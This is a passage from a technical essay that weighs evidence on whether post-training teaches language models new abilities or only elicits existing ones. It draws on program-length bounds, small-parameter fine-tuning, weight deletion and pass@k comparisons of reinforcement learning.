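EDL measures the information in one route to an ability, and a different route might need less. *Requential Coding* (2026) criticises the step-by-step coding that Alice uses because it encodes the exact sequence of data, however little the model learns from it. It proposes a code in which a teacher model selects training samples from the student's own outputs, and only the selections are recorded. EDL removes many of the bits due to unpredictable data by subtracting the final loss, but it still isn't the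 minimum amount of information needed to produce the gain.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to get at that minimum directly. They define the complexity of a task at a given score as the length of the shortest program that achieves it. The program may be anything, including a prompt, a set of training examples or a list of weight changes. If the program can use a model's weights for free, its minimum length is the task's complexity given that model:

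C(T at score δ | θ) = the smallest length of P such that P, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T

Here T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights and P a program. The information the model contains about the task is the task's complexity without the model minus its complexity with the model. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many practically useful tasks need long programs without a pretrained model but only short ones with it.

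No algorithm can compute the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues build many programs and keep the shortest they find for each score. They count the Python script and any data or weights it contains, but not standard software libraries. Some programs contain a compressed prompt, some contain compressed training examples and fine-tune the model on them when run, and some contain trained weights, usually for LoRA. The programs with training examples resemble Alice's messages, except that they must include the questions as well as the labels, and nothing is subtracted from their length for the final loss.

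A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough for Olmo3-32B to score 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The model had only been pretrained, and without adaptation the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Much of the program was probably the script needed to run the model. The shortest successful programs were generally prompts, and the script for a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If this program used a prompt, the compressed prompt took up only about 650 bits.

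So little information could hardly have taught the model arithmetic and reading from scratch. But the program may have done little more than get the model to state a final answer, so the result does not distinguish a gain in ability from a change in format.

Other parts of the curves rise much more slowly:

| Pretrained-only model | Test | Program length | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2 |
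| Olmo3-32B | GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4 |
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6 |
| Olmo3-7B | IFEval | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5 |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4 |

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in lower case. SmolLM3 is a small open model.

For Olmo3-32B, the last six points on GSM8K took about 275 times as many bits as the whole first program. The first large gain can therefore take few bits even if the last few points take many. This is how Vergara-Browne and colleagues can accept the finding by Raghavendra and colleagues that scores keep rising with more examples and still defend the superficial alignment hypothesis.

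### How loose the upper bounds are

Each program's length is only an upper bound on the information needed, because a shorter program might also work. The 50-billion-bit figure for SmolLM3 reflects the programs Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried more than how much the model had to learn. It is roughly the size of all the model's weights, at 16 bits for each of its three billion parameters, so the program apparently contained a complete fine-tuned copy. The researchers put the whole GSM8K training set at only about 30 million bits. In principle, a program could hold that data and repeat the training, which would make it more than 1,000 times shorter.

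The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. In theory, switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount could easily be larger than 4,358 bits. The length also doesn't include the work of finding the program. Someone may have to try thousands of training examples or settings to find a short program that works, just as Wang and colleagues used a large labelled set to find their one good maths problem. A short program means that little information is enough to bring out an ability, but not that a person without expertise could easily find that information.

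A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the complexity of GSM8K without a model. If a short program could solve a task by itself, a short program that solves it using a model wouldn't be evidence of what the model contained. The "-ka" rule has this problem, because it takes one line of Python. GSM8K is a better case, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues got at most 1.1% from a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B. Pretraining clearly supplied something that their programs couldn't supply by themselves.

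### What later training changes

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on models that developers had trained further after pretraining. The pretrained-only Olmo3-7B needed a five-million-bit program to reach its best GSM8K score. For the post-trained versions of Olmo3-7B and SmolLM3, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. The scores also rose, and SmolLM3's best GSM8K result went from 58.4% to 82.8%. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes a high score possible and that post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it.

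This fits their hypothesis, but teaching would also shorten the program. Once a model uses an ability readily, a short program is enough, wherever the ability came from. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the developers of both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, which could partly explain the drop. They added two more tasks, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another, to help separate the effects. The comparison also seems to include a stage of training between pretraining and post-training, which for SmolLM3 covered 3.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The shorter programs might therefore reflect easier access to old abilities, newly learned ones, or both.

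The pretrained-only models give clearer evidence about elicitation because they had not yet gone through the later stages of training. In English-to-French translation, for example, a program of 3,992 bits (about 500 bytes) raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. A French vocabulary would not fit in 500 bytes, so the model must have learned the language in pretraining.

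That argument depends on knowing roughly how much information the ability requires, and there is no general threshold below which a gain counts as elicitation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole curve instead of setting one. Donoway and colleagues refer to EDL that is small relative to the improvement but don't say how small. In the plural test, 545 bytes would be far too little for a dictionary of a little-written language, but it is enough for about 90 words of English, which might well cover that language's main rules for forming plurals.

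## How few parameters had to change?

Developers can also limit what a model learns by letting training adjust only a few parameters. If they allow it 13 parameters of 16 bits each, training can only choose among 2²⁰⁸ versions of the model, so it can add at most 208 bits, or 26 bytes, which is room for about four words of English. A method for solving maths problems doesn't fit in 26 bytes, so if the model's score on them then rises sharply, most of the method must already have been in the base model. This limit applies to any kind of training, including RLVR, which the theory behind EDL does not cover.

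Researchers often report such results as the "gap recovered", which is the score gain over the base model from restricted training divided by the gain from full fine-tuning.

### Intrinsic dimension

An early version of the test comes from Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They worked with RoBERTa and similar models, which have hundreds of millions of weights. Instead of training the weights directly, they trained a short list of numbers and used a fixed random projection to turn it into a change to every weight:

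θ = θ₀ + P(v)

Here θ₀ is the pretrained weights, v is the list of d trainable numbers and P is the projection. Training can change every weight, but only along d random directions. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d for which training reaches a satisfactory score, which Aghajanyan and colleagues set at 90% of the score from full fine-tuning.

Adjusting 207 numbers was enough for RoBERTa-Large to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and adjusting 774 was enough for a similar task with pairs of questions. The directions are random, so they contain no information about the task. Better directions might require fewer numbers, so these figures are upper bounds.

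However, a model can reach 90% of full fine-tuning's score with much less than 90% of its gain. Suppose a model that always gives the more common answer scores 68%, and full fine-tuning reaches 90%. The target is then 81%, which requires only 13 of the 22 points gained, or 59%.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 updates. The dimension fell steadily during pretraining, although the model never saw the tasks' training data. This comparison with earlier checkpoints, which label counts also need, shows that pretraining supplied something useful. It doesn't show that the model could already do the tasks, since getting better at reading in general would also make each task easier to learn.

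### LoRA and random parameters

LoRA restricts training in a different way. For a layer with weight matrix W, the fine-tuned matrix is:

W′ = W + AB

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. LoRA freezes them and trains A, which has 4,096 rows and r columns, and B, which has r rows and 4,096 columns. B reduces the layer's input to r numbers, where r is the rank, and A turns those into an addition to the layer's output. At rank 16, A and B contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the number in W, and at rank 1 they contain 8,192.

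These numbers are still large for this test. A rank-1 LoRA on every layer of an eight-billion-parameter model trains about three million parameters, which take up six megabytes at 16 bits each.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained far fewer parameters, chosen at random. Training as few as 10 to 100 recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between pretrained-only and fully fine-tuned models, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered across tasks, model sizes and model families.

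Such a curve has no natural point at which elicitation ends and teaching begins. Suppose it is logistic in the logarithm of the parameter count, with 50% of the gap recovered at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000. Training 10 parameters would then recover 19% of the gap, training 1,000 would recover 81%, and recovering 99% would take about 130,000. As with label counts, whether fine-tuning counts as elicitation or teaching depends on the target score.

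At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, far too little for most skills, but 10,000 parameters hold 20 kilobytes, or about 3,300 words, enough for a short manual. The low end of the curve is therefore the strongest evidence for elicitation, but it covers at most half of the gap. That half may be largely a change in format, since format-only training produced most of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's gain on MATH-500.

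### Thirteen parameters

Morris and colleagues designed TinyLoRA to reduce the count still further. Their update to each layer is:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a singular value decomposition of W, which finds the directions in which the layer acts most strongly. Morris and colleagues kept the two strongest directions. Each P is a fixed random matrix that mixes those directions, and training sets only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. Layers can share these numbers, so the whole model may have as few as one trainable parameter.

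Reinforcement learning on GSM8K brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, to 91% by training 13 parameters. SFT with the same number of parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and SFT reached 84%.

How much the model gained is less clear, because the paper gives two scores for the model before training. The text compares these results with a baseline of 76%, but a table of results from training on harder problems lists the same untrained model at 88.2%. Training 13 parameters added 15 points if the baseline is 76%, but about three if it is 88.2%, in which case SFT made the model worse.

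The table also lists 76.0% for the smaller 3B model, so someone may have copied the wrong number, but different test conditions are perhaps a more likely explanation. In another experiment, Morris and colleagues report that the 3B model rose by more than ten points to 70%, so it scored below 60% before training, compared with 76.0% in the table. Their set-up therefore seems to produce lower baselines than the earlier study from which they took the table's untrained scores. If so, a different prompt or grader could also have produced most of the 15 points.

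The results on a wider set of tests don't depend on this discrepancy as much. Morris and colleagues trained models on hard maths problems and averaged their scores over six benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained (%) | Fully fine-tuned (%) | Parameters in TinyLoRA | Score with TinyLoRA (%) | Gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 48.0 | 16 | 37.1 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 48.0 | 504 | 46.1 | 88 |
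| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 55.2 | 13 | 50.1 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 55.2 | 196 | 53.2 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 59.5 | 196 | 43.7 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 59.5 | 392 | 52.8 | 70 |

Training just 26 bytes of parameters recovered 66% of the gap, but nearly two thirds of that gain comes from two competitions, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, which have only 70 problems between them. The untrained and fully fine-tuned scores both come from the earlier study, so differences in method could also affect the percentages.

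Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) propose something similar for ordinary LoRA, that reinforcement learning quickly adapts the format of the model's reasoning and leaves its knowledge mostly alone. Their best model cost about nine dollars to train and evaluate, and the training raised the number of AIME 2024 problems it solved from seven to 13 out of 30. But their base model had already been distilled, meaning trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, so distillation may have taught the ability even if reinforcement learning only brought it out.

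The number of parameters needed also varies with the model. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed around ten times as many as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. That would fit the idea that prior knowledge lowers the number. Larger models also needed fewer parameters, as Aghajanyan and colleagues had found with older models. This may be because larger models know more, but they may also just be easier to steer.

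### Deleting weights

An even stricter-sounding rule lets training change weights only by setting them to zero. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*. Their method, Deletion Tuning, works on one matrix in each block of the network, the gate projection, which controls how much of a signal passes through. During training, each weight in that matrix has a score that determines how much of the weight to keep. By the end, the method keeps the weights with positive scores unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

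In the main reinforcement learning runs, the method deleted fewer than 0.05% of each model's weights. This raised the GSM8K score of an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 60.3% to 83.6%, while full fine-tuning reached 83.2%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had only been pretrained rose from 40.2% to 52.3% across six maths tests, again slightly above full fine-tuning. As a control, Lu and colleagues deleted weights with a standard pruning method instead of learning which to delete, and no model gained more than 2.4 points.

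Smaller models did less well. Lu and colleagues say that these models recovered 90% to 99% of full fine-tuning's accuracy, but this is again a share of the score rather than of the improvement. The 3B Qwen model reached 95% of the fully fine-tuned score but only 64% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. A one-billion-parameter Llama model had a large gain, from 1.2% to 54.4% on GSM8K. It had already been instruction-tuned, so its low starting score probably means it often failed to give an answer that the grader could read.

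Deleting "fewer than 0.05%" of a model's weights takes far more information to specify than TinyLoRA's 13 parameters. In the eight-billion-parameter model, it comes to about 3.7 million deleted weights. Anyone who wants to reproduce the model has to know which ones, and the compressed list takes 8.4 megabytes, more than 300,000 times as much as TinyLoRA's 26 bytes. The choice of which weights to delete can carry new information, just as the positions of the holes in a punched card do. Some of the list is noise, because the method starts by deleting about 0.18% of the gate weights, mostly at random, and the number deleted at the end is close to that.

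The training rewards set a much tighter limit. On GSM8K, the model made about 90,000 attempts, and each right-or-wrong reward conveyed at most one bit, so the rewards supplied no more than about 11 kilobytes of information about which answers were correct. This is some evidence that the model already had much of the ability, but it applies equally to full fine-tuning with the same rewards, so deleting weights adds little further evidence.

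Lu and colleagues say their models acquired new capabilities, rather than having existing ones elicited, because after training they could solve some problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts. They also report that deletion matches full fine-tuning in SFT and in a form of self-distillation, at the largest sizes they tried, but they give the share of weights deleted only for the reinforcement learning runs. The share was probably larger in self-distillation, where the compressed lists for a 7B model took 27 and 47 megabytes, compared with 6.9 megabytes for reinforcement learning.

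### A small change can carry a new fact

Even a rank-one change can insert a fact that the model did not know, so a low-rank change is not necessarily elicitation. When r is 1, A is a single column and B is a single row. An editor can choose B so that it gives 1 when the layer's input represents the Eiffel Tower and nearly 0 otherwise. The editor can then choose an A that makes the model name a different city when it is added to the layer's output. Meng, Bau and colleagues used an edit of this kind, called ROME, to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022).

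If a rank-one edit makes a model place a landmark in the wrong city, the model can't have known that beforehand, because it is false. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-one edit is specified by 8,192 numbers, while picking one city out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits. A low-rank change therefore has plenty of room for new content.

The edit does rely heavily on pretraining. The model already has representations of the tower and Rome, and it can use a location when answering questions. It only has to learn a new link between the tower and Rome. Even TinyLoRA's 208 bits could in principle encode about 20 such links, although TinyLoRA restricts the directions in which the weights can change, which might make the links impossible to learn in practice.

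Evaluators should compare how much information the changed parameters can hold with how much the skill requires. Twenty-six bytes is very little for grade-school mathematics but more than enough for the "-ka" plural rule. A small parameter count therefore can't rule out that fine-tuning taught the model a simple skill, and small label counts and low EDL have the same weakness.

### When low-rank training falls behind

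If a small update that succeeds suggests elicitation, one that falls short of full fine-tuning might seem to suggest teaching. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared the two methods on Llama-2-7B, a pretrained-only model. They trained it either on up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical text, or on much smaller sets of questions with answers. The table gives the best scores for full fine-tuning and for LoRA at rank 256, the highest rank they compared:

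| Training data | Test | LoRA, rank 256 (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code, 20 billion tokens | HumanEval (programming) | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Raw mathematical text, 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| Coding questions and answers, 73 million tokens | HumanEval (programming) | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Maths questions and answers, 103 million tokens | GSM8K | 63.4 | 64.2 |

LoRA roughly matched full fine-tuning on the smaller datasets but fell behind on the large collections of raw text, where one would expect fine-tuning to teach the most. Lower ranks were enough for maths questions but not for code. At rank 64, LoRA reached 62.4% in maths, close to full fine-tuning, but only 41.7% in code. Biderman and colleagues suggest that English maths problems are closer to what the model saw in pretraining.

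That would support using the required rank as a sign that fine-tuning taught the model something, but the amount of information in the data could also explain the difference. The maths set consists of reworded problems from two existing training sets, so it contains a lot of repetition. The coding set has fewer tokens but may still contain more information.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, varied the rank from 1 to 512 and found a similar limit. Low-rank training kept pace with full fine-tuning at first, then learned more slowly after a number of steps that depended on the rank. Thinking Machines concludes that LoRA falls behind when the data contain more information than the trained parameters can store. Language-model datasets usually contain about one bit per token, and earlier work found that networks can store about two bits per parameter. At those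 rates, memorising 100 million tokens would take about 50 million parameters.

But that counts all the information in the text, including arbitrary wording that doesn't improve the model's answers to new questions. A model that already had the skill could still run out of capacity while learning the exact phrasing of its examples. EDL is a better guide here, although the different capacity limits that Donoway and colleagues found for elicitation and teaching remain unexplained.

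LoRA can also fall behind full fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to capacity. Thinking Machines found that LoRA did worse when applied only to attention layers, which move information between words, than when applied to the other main layers with about the same number of parameters. Large training batches hurt LoRA more than they hurt full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help. LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning did. An evaluator who sees a shortfall should therefore tune these settings separately for each method before raising the rank. If raising the rank then closes the gap, capacity was probably the cause, though the extra capacity may have been needed for style as well as skill.

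In reinforcement learning, a small adapter matching full fine-tuning is weak evidence of elicitation. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, and rank-1 LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning. The rewards contained at most 320,000 bits, while the LoRA had three million parameters, so it had room for whatever the rewards could teach, even if that was entirely new to the model. Only much smaller updates, such as those in TinyLoRA, meaningfully limit how much training can add.

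The TinyLoRA results also give the clearest reason not to conclude that fine-tuning taught a model something just because a small update falls behind. With 13 parameters, SFT scored eight points lower than reinforcement learning, and Morris and colleagues found that it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match. They suggest that SFT has to absorb every detail of the example solutions, relevant or not, whereas rewards indicate only which attempts succeeded. A 26-byte change could bring out the ability in both cases, so SFT's shortfall reflects how much the model had to imitate rather than a missing ability.

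## Could the base model already do it if sampled many times?

Evaluators can also test whether a base model already has an ability without training it, by giving it the same problem hundreds of times and checking whether any attempt is right. If the base model succeeds once in 100 attempts and the fine-tuned model succeeds nearly every time, fine-tuning may only have made the model succeed more often at something it could already do.

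### Pass@k and lucky guesses

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 1% chance per attempt, the model has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from samples. They draw n answers to each problem, where n is at least k, count the number c that are correct, and average this quantity over the problems:

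1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose only wrong ones. If two out of ten answers are correct and k is 5, then 56 of the 252 choices contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 78%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages to the true pass@k. Using 2/10 as p in the first formula would give 67%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

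A high pass@k can come from luck. In the plural test, a model that guesses among four options has a 99% chance of getting a question right at least once in 16 attempts. Open-ended questions reduce this problem but don't remove it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time, and 8,192 would almost always include it. Pass@k is more trustworthy for programming, because a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

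### How reinforcement learning amplifies a rare success

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model tries to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(q ‖ p₀)

Here p₀ is the base model's distribution of answers, q is the tuned model's distribution, KL is a standard measure of how far q is from p₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Li and Liu derive the distribution that does best on this objective:

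q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

R(x, y) is the reward for answer y to problem x, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula multiplies the weight of every correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and leaves the weight of wrong answers unchanged. If the base model is right 1% of the time, the correct answers then have a total weight of about 220 and the wrong ones 0.99, so the tuned model is right 99.6% of the time. With a much heavier penalty, β = 1, it would be right only 2.7% of the time.

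A jump from 1% to 99.6% therefore doesn't require any answer that the base model couldn't already give. However, the formula describes an ideal end point that training may never reach. An answer that starts with a one-in-a-million chance should end up at 2.2%, but a model that makes eight attempts at each problem will almost never produce it, so training will rarely get to reinforce it.

The formula also implies that the chance of success rises on every problem where it was above zero, so pass@k should not fall for any k. If it does fall after training, the model has become less likely to solve some problems, which ideal reweighting would not cause.

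### The base model overtakes

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they started from models that had only been pretrained, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They tested these on six benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME 2024, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For programming and questions about images, they started from models that developers had already fine-tuned.

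The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without giving them new reasoning abilities.

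They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from a set called Omni-MATH and tracked both measures (all figures are percentages):

| Training steps | Held-out Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Held-out Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
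| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Between steps 150 and 450, the model's pass@1 on the held-out problems rose by 3.2 points, while its pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. Pass@256 fell even on the training problems, from 67.2% to 64.3%. These runs had no KL penalty, but adding a small one made pass@128 much worse, whereas a penalty that preserved the base model's range of solutions would be expected to improve it.

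The same experiments include exceptions to the claim that base models always solve more problems when sampled enough times. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and the models trained with each did slightly better than the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256. Three of the six also beat the base model on the held-out problems, by at most 0.6 points. The results better support the weaker claim that training greatly improved single attempts but either barely changed or reduced the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts.

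Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. For each model, Yue and colleagues took the GSM8K problems it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts and read the reasoning behind its correct answers. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, excluding those the model could guess, the base model had a valid solution for five of six and the trained model for four of six. These are small samples, but the base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where lucky guesses matter much less.

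Training also makes a model's answers less varied, which reduces the benefit of extra attempts, but this explains only part of why the trained model falls behind the base model. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature (a setting that controls how random sampling is) until its answers were about as varied as the base model's, it improved slightly but still did worse than the base model.

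A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, is a useful control. It started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and did better than that base model at every k. Pass@k can therefore detect new abilities when training supplies solutions from outside, so the lack of a similar improvement after RLVR is some evidence that RLVR did not add new abilities.

Yue and colleagues go further and claim that every reasoning path in the trained model already existed in the base model. Their direct evidence is that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's responses, but they checked this on only two AIME problems. This makes the claim plausible for those two problems but provides little evidence about the rest.

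### Longer training

These training runs may have been too short and too narrow, as Liu and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper on ProRL, a recipe that continues reinforcement learning for much longer. ProRL penalizes KL divergence from a reference model, but periodically replaces that reference with a more recent version of the model being trained. In the ideal formula, these resets let the reweighting compound, so an answer with a one-in-a-million probability would reach 2.2% before the first reset and 99.8% by the end of the next round.

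In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. The base model was a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL.

Out of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the base model never solved, and failed on 175 that the base model did solve. The totals combine quite different patterns:

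- On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised the single-attempt score from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.
- On puzzles about counting legs, it raised the single-attempt score from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model reached 40% and ProRL only 30%.
- On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts, which is the best evidence here of new ability.

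Some of these gains and losses must be noise. A model that solves a question once in 1,000 attempts on average will appear to solve it in only 64% of tests with 1,024 attempts, so testing the same model twice would also produce questions "gained" and "lost". Noise should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain why losses outnumber gains by more than three to one. Comparing the base model with a second batch of its own answers would show how many of the 48 gains noise could explain.

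More training with a standard recipe didn't help. When Wu and colleagues followed a similar 1.5B model through 300 steps of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, its pass@256 on olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with DAPO and with SFT. On Minerva, the DAPO model scored 40.8% with one attempt and the SFT model 36.0%, but with 256 attempts the SFT model reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%. As in the distillation experiment, the model could solve more problems after training on supplied solutions and fewer after being rewarded for its own attempts.

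ProRL provides some evidence that longer training can add abilities, but only on a few tasks and with considerable losses elsewhere.

### Scoring the reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects that pass@k counts right answers reached by bad reasoning. It proposes CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same estimator but counts an attempt as correct only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct.

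They compared the base Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO, sampling up to 1,024 solutions per problem. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each solution several times. The base model caught up as usual on ordinary pass@k. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was largest on AIME 2025, whose problems came out after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorised the answers. The difference was slight on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and absent on Minerva.

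This objection is serious for pass@k on AIME, where random guessing would often hit the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts, but weaker for the programming results. The comparison also covers only one pair of models and relies on a judge that makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly approves 1% of flawed solutions, a problem with 50 correct answers reached by flawed reasoning has a 39% chance of counting as solved. These wrong approvals would mainly raise the base model's score, so they can't explain the gap, but the judge could have created it by rejecting valid but untidy solutions. Wen and colleagues report results under both the strictest rule, where every judgement must be favourable, and the most lenient, where one is enough, and they checked some judgements by hand.

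Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning even though its rewards depend only on the final answer, assuming that correct reasoning leads to a right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. Suppose 10% of attempts reason correctly, and these reach the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. The average reward is then 0.27. Attempts with correct reasoning receive 0.63 more than this on average and the others receive 0.07 less, so training makes correct reasoning more common.

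This explains how training could improve reasoning without checking it, but it is equally consistent with elicitation. If the base model never reasoned correctly about a problem, training would have no correct reasoning to reward. In the paper's own training run, correct reasoning on held-out problems improved within the first 20 steps, which also looks more like the model using an existing ability than learning a new one.

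### Problems on which every attempt fails

GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, compares the reward for each attempt at a problem with the average for its group of attempts. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of eight attempts will all fail 99.2% of the time. GRPO therefore helps least with problems that require a new ability.

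Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, try to get around this with a curriculum. They first sample the model up to 256 times per problem to find those it solves very rarely or never. A teacher model then writes solutions to 20 of these, and the original model trains on them with supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They repeat this cycle three times.

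Across five models, both pretrained-only and already fine-tuned, this curriculum raised pass@256 on maths benchmarks by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while standard RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The curriculum clearly did something that standard training did not, but the teacher's solutions brought in outside information, so the result isn't evidence that a model can learn something new from rewards alone. The student could have learned new methods from the solutions or merely started to use habits it already had. Sixty examples are very few, but each contains a whole worked solution, and Cai and colleagues asked the teacher to show self-checking and several approaches.

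### Agents that use tools

A model that can search for information may do better by taking more steps within each attempt, as well as by making more attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each can use the search tool up to T times. At T = 0, this is ordinary pass@k.

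They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, and gave it a search tool covering ten paragraphs per question. They trained one copy with GRPO and another with SFT on expert demonstrations, using the same 200 questions for both. The most interesting test used 100 "bridge" questions, such as asking for the nationality of a film's director, where one search should reveal what to search for next. With up to five searches per attempt, the scores were:

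| Attempts (k) | Base model (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) | SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3 | 33.5 | 27.4 |
| 4 | 53.5 | 54.1 | 48.9 |
| 16 | 67.5 | 69.0 | 64.1 |
| 64 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 73.0 |

The model trained with reinforcement learning scored slightly below the base model at low k and above it as k grew, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. On questions that need two independent searches, its lead shrank as usual, from nine points at k = 1 to four at k = 64.

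Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, but the evidence is weak. The four-point lead over the base model comes from five questions gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. A checkpoint from 150 steps earlier led by only one point. The evidence that reinforcement learning did better than SFT is stronger. Of the bridge questions that only one of the two methods solved, reinforcement learning solved nine and SFT solved one.

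It is also unclear how much the gain depends on chaining searches. Zhai and colleagues say that bridge questions can't be answered with a single search, but the base model solved 67% of them when given 64 attempts with one search each. Neither the base model nor the trained model improved much beyond two searches.

Zhai and colleagues' own analysis points towards elicitation. The trained model's search queries were fairly predictable to the base model, and they conclude that training mostly made the base model use its more successful existing strategies more often. They call the result a new capability because the base model failed all 64 attempts at each of the five questions. But a model with a 4% chance of success per attempt would fail 64 times in a row about 7% of the time, so the base model may have been able to answer some of them.

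### Does pretraining set a ceiling?

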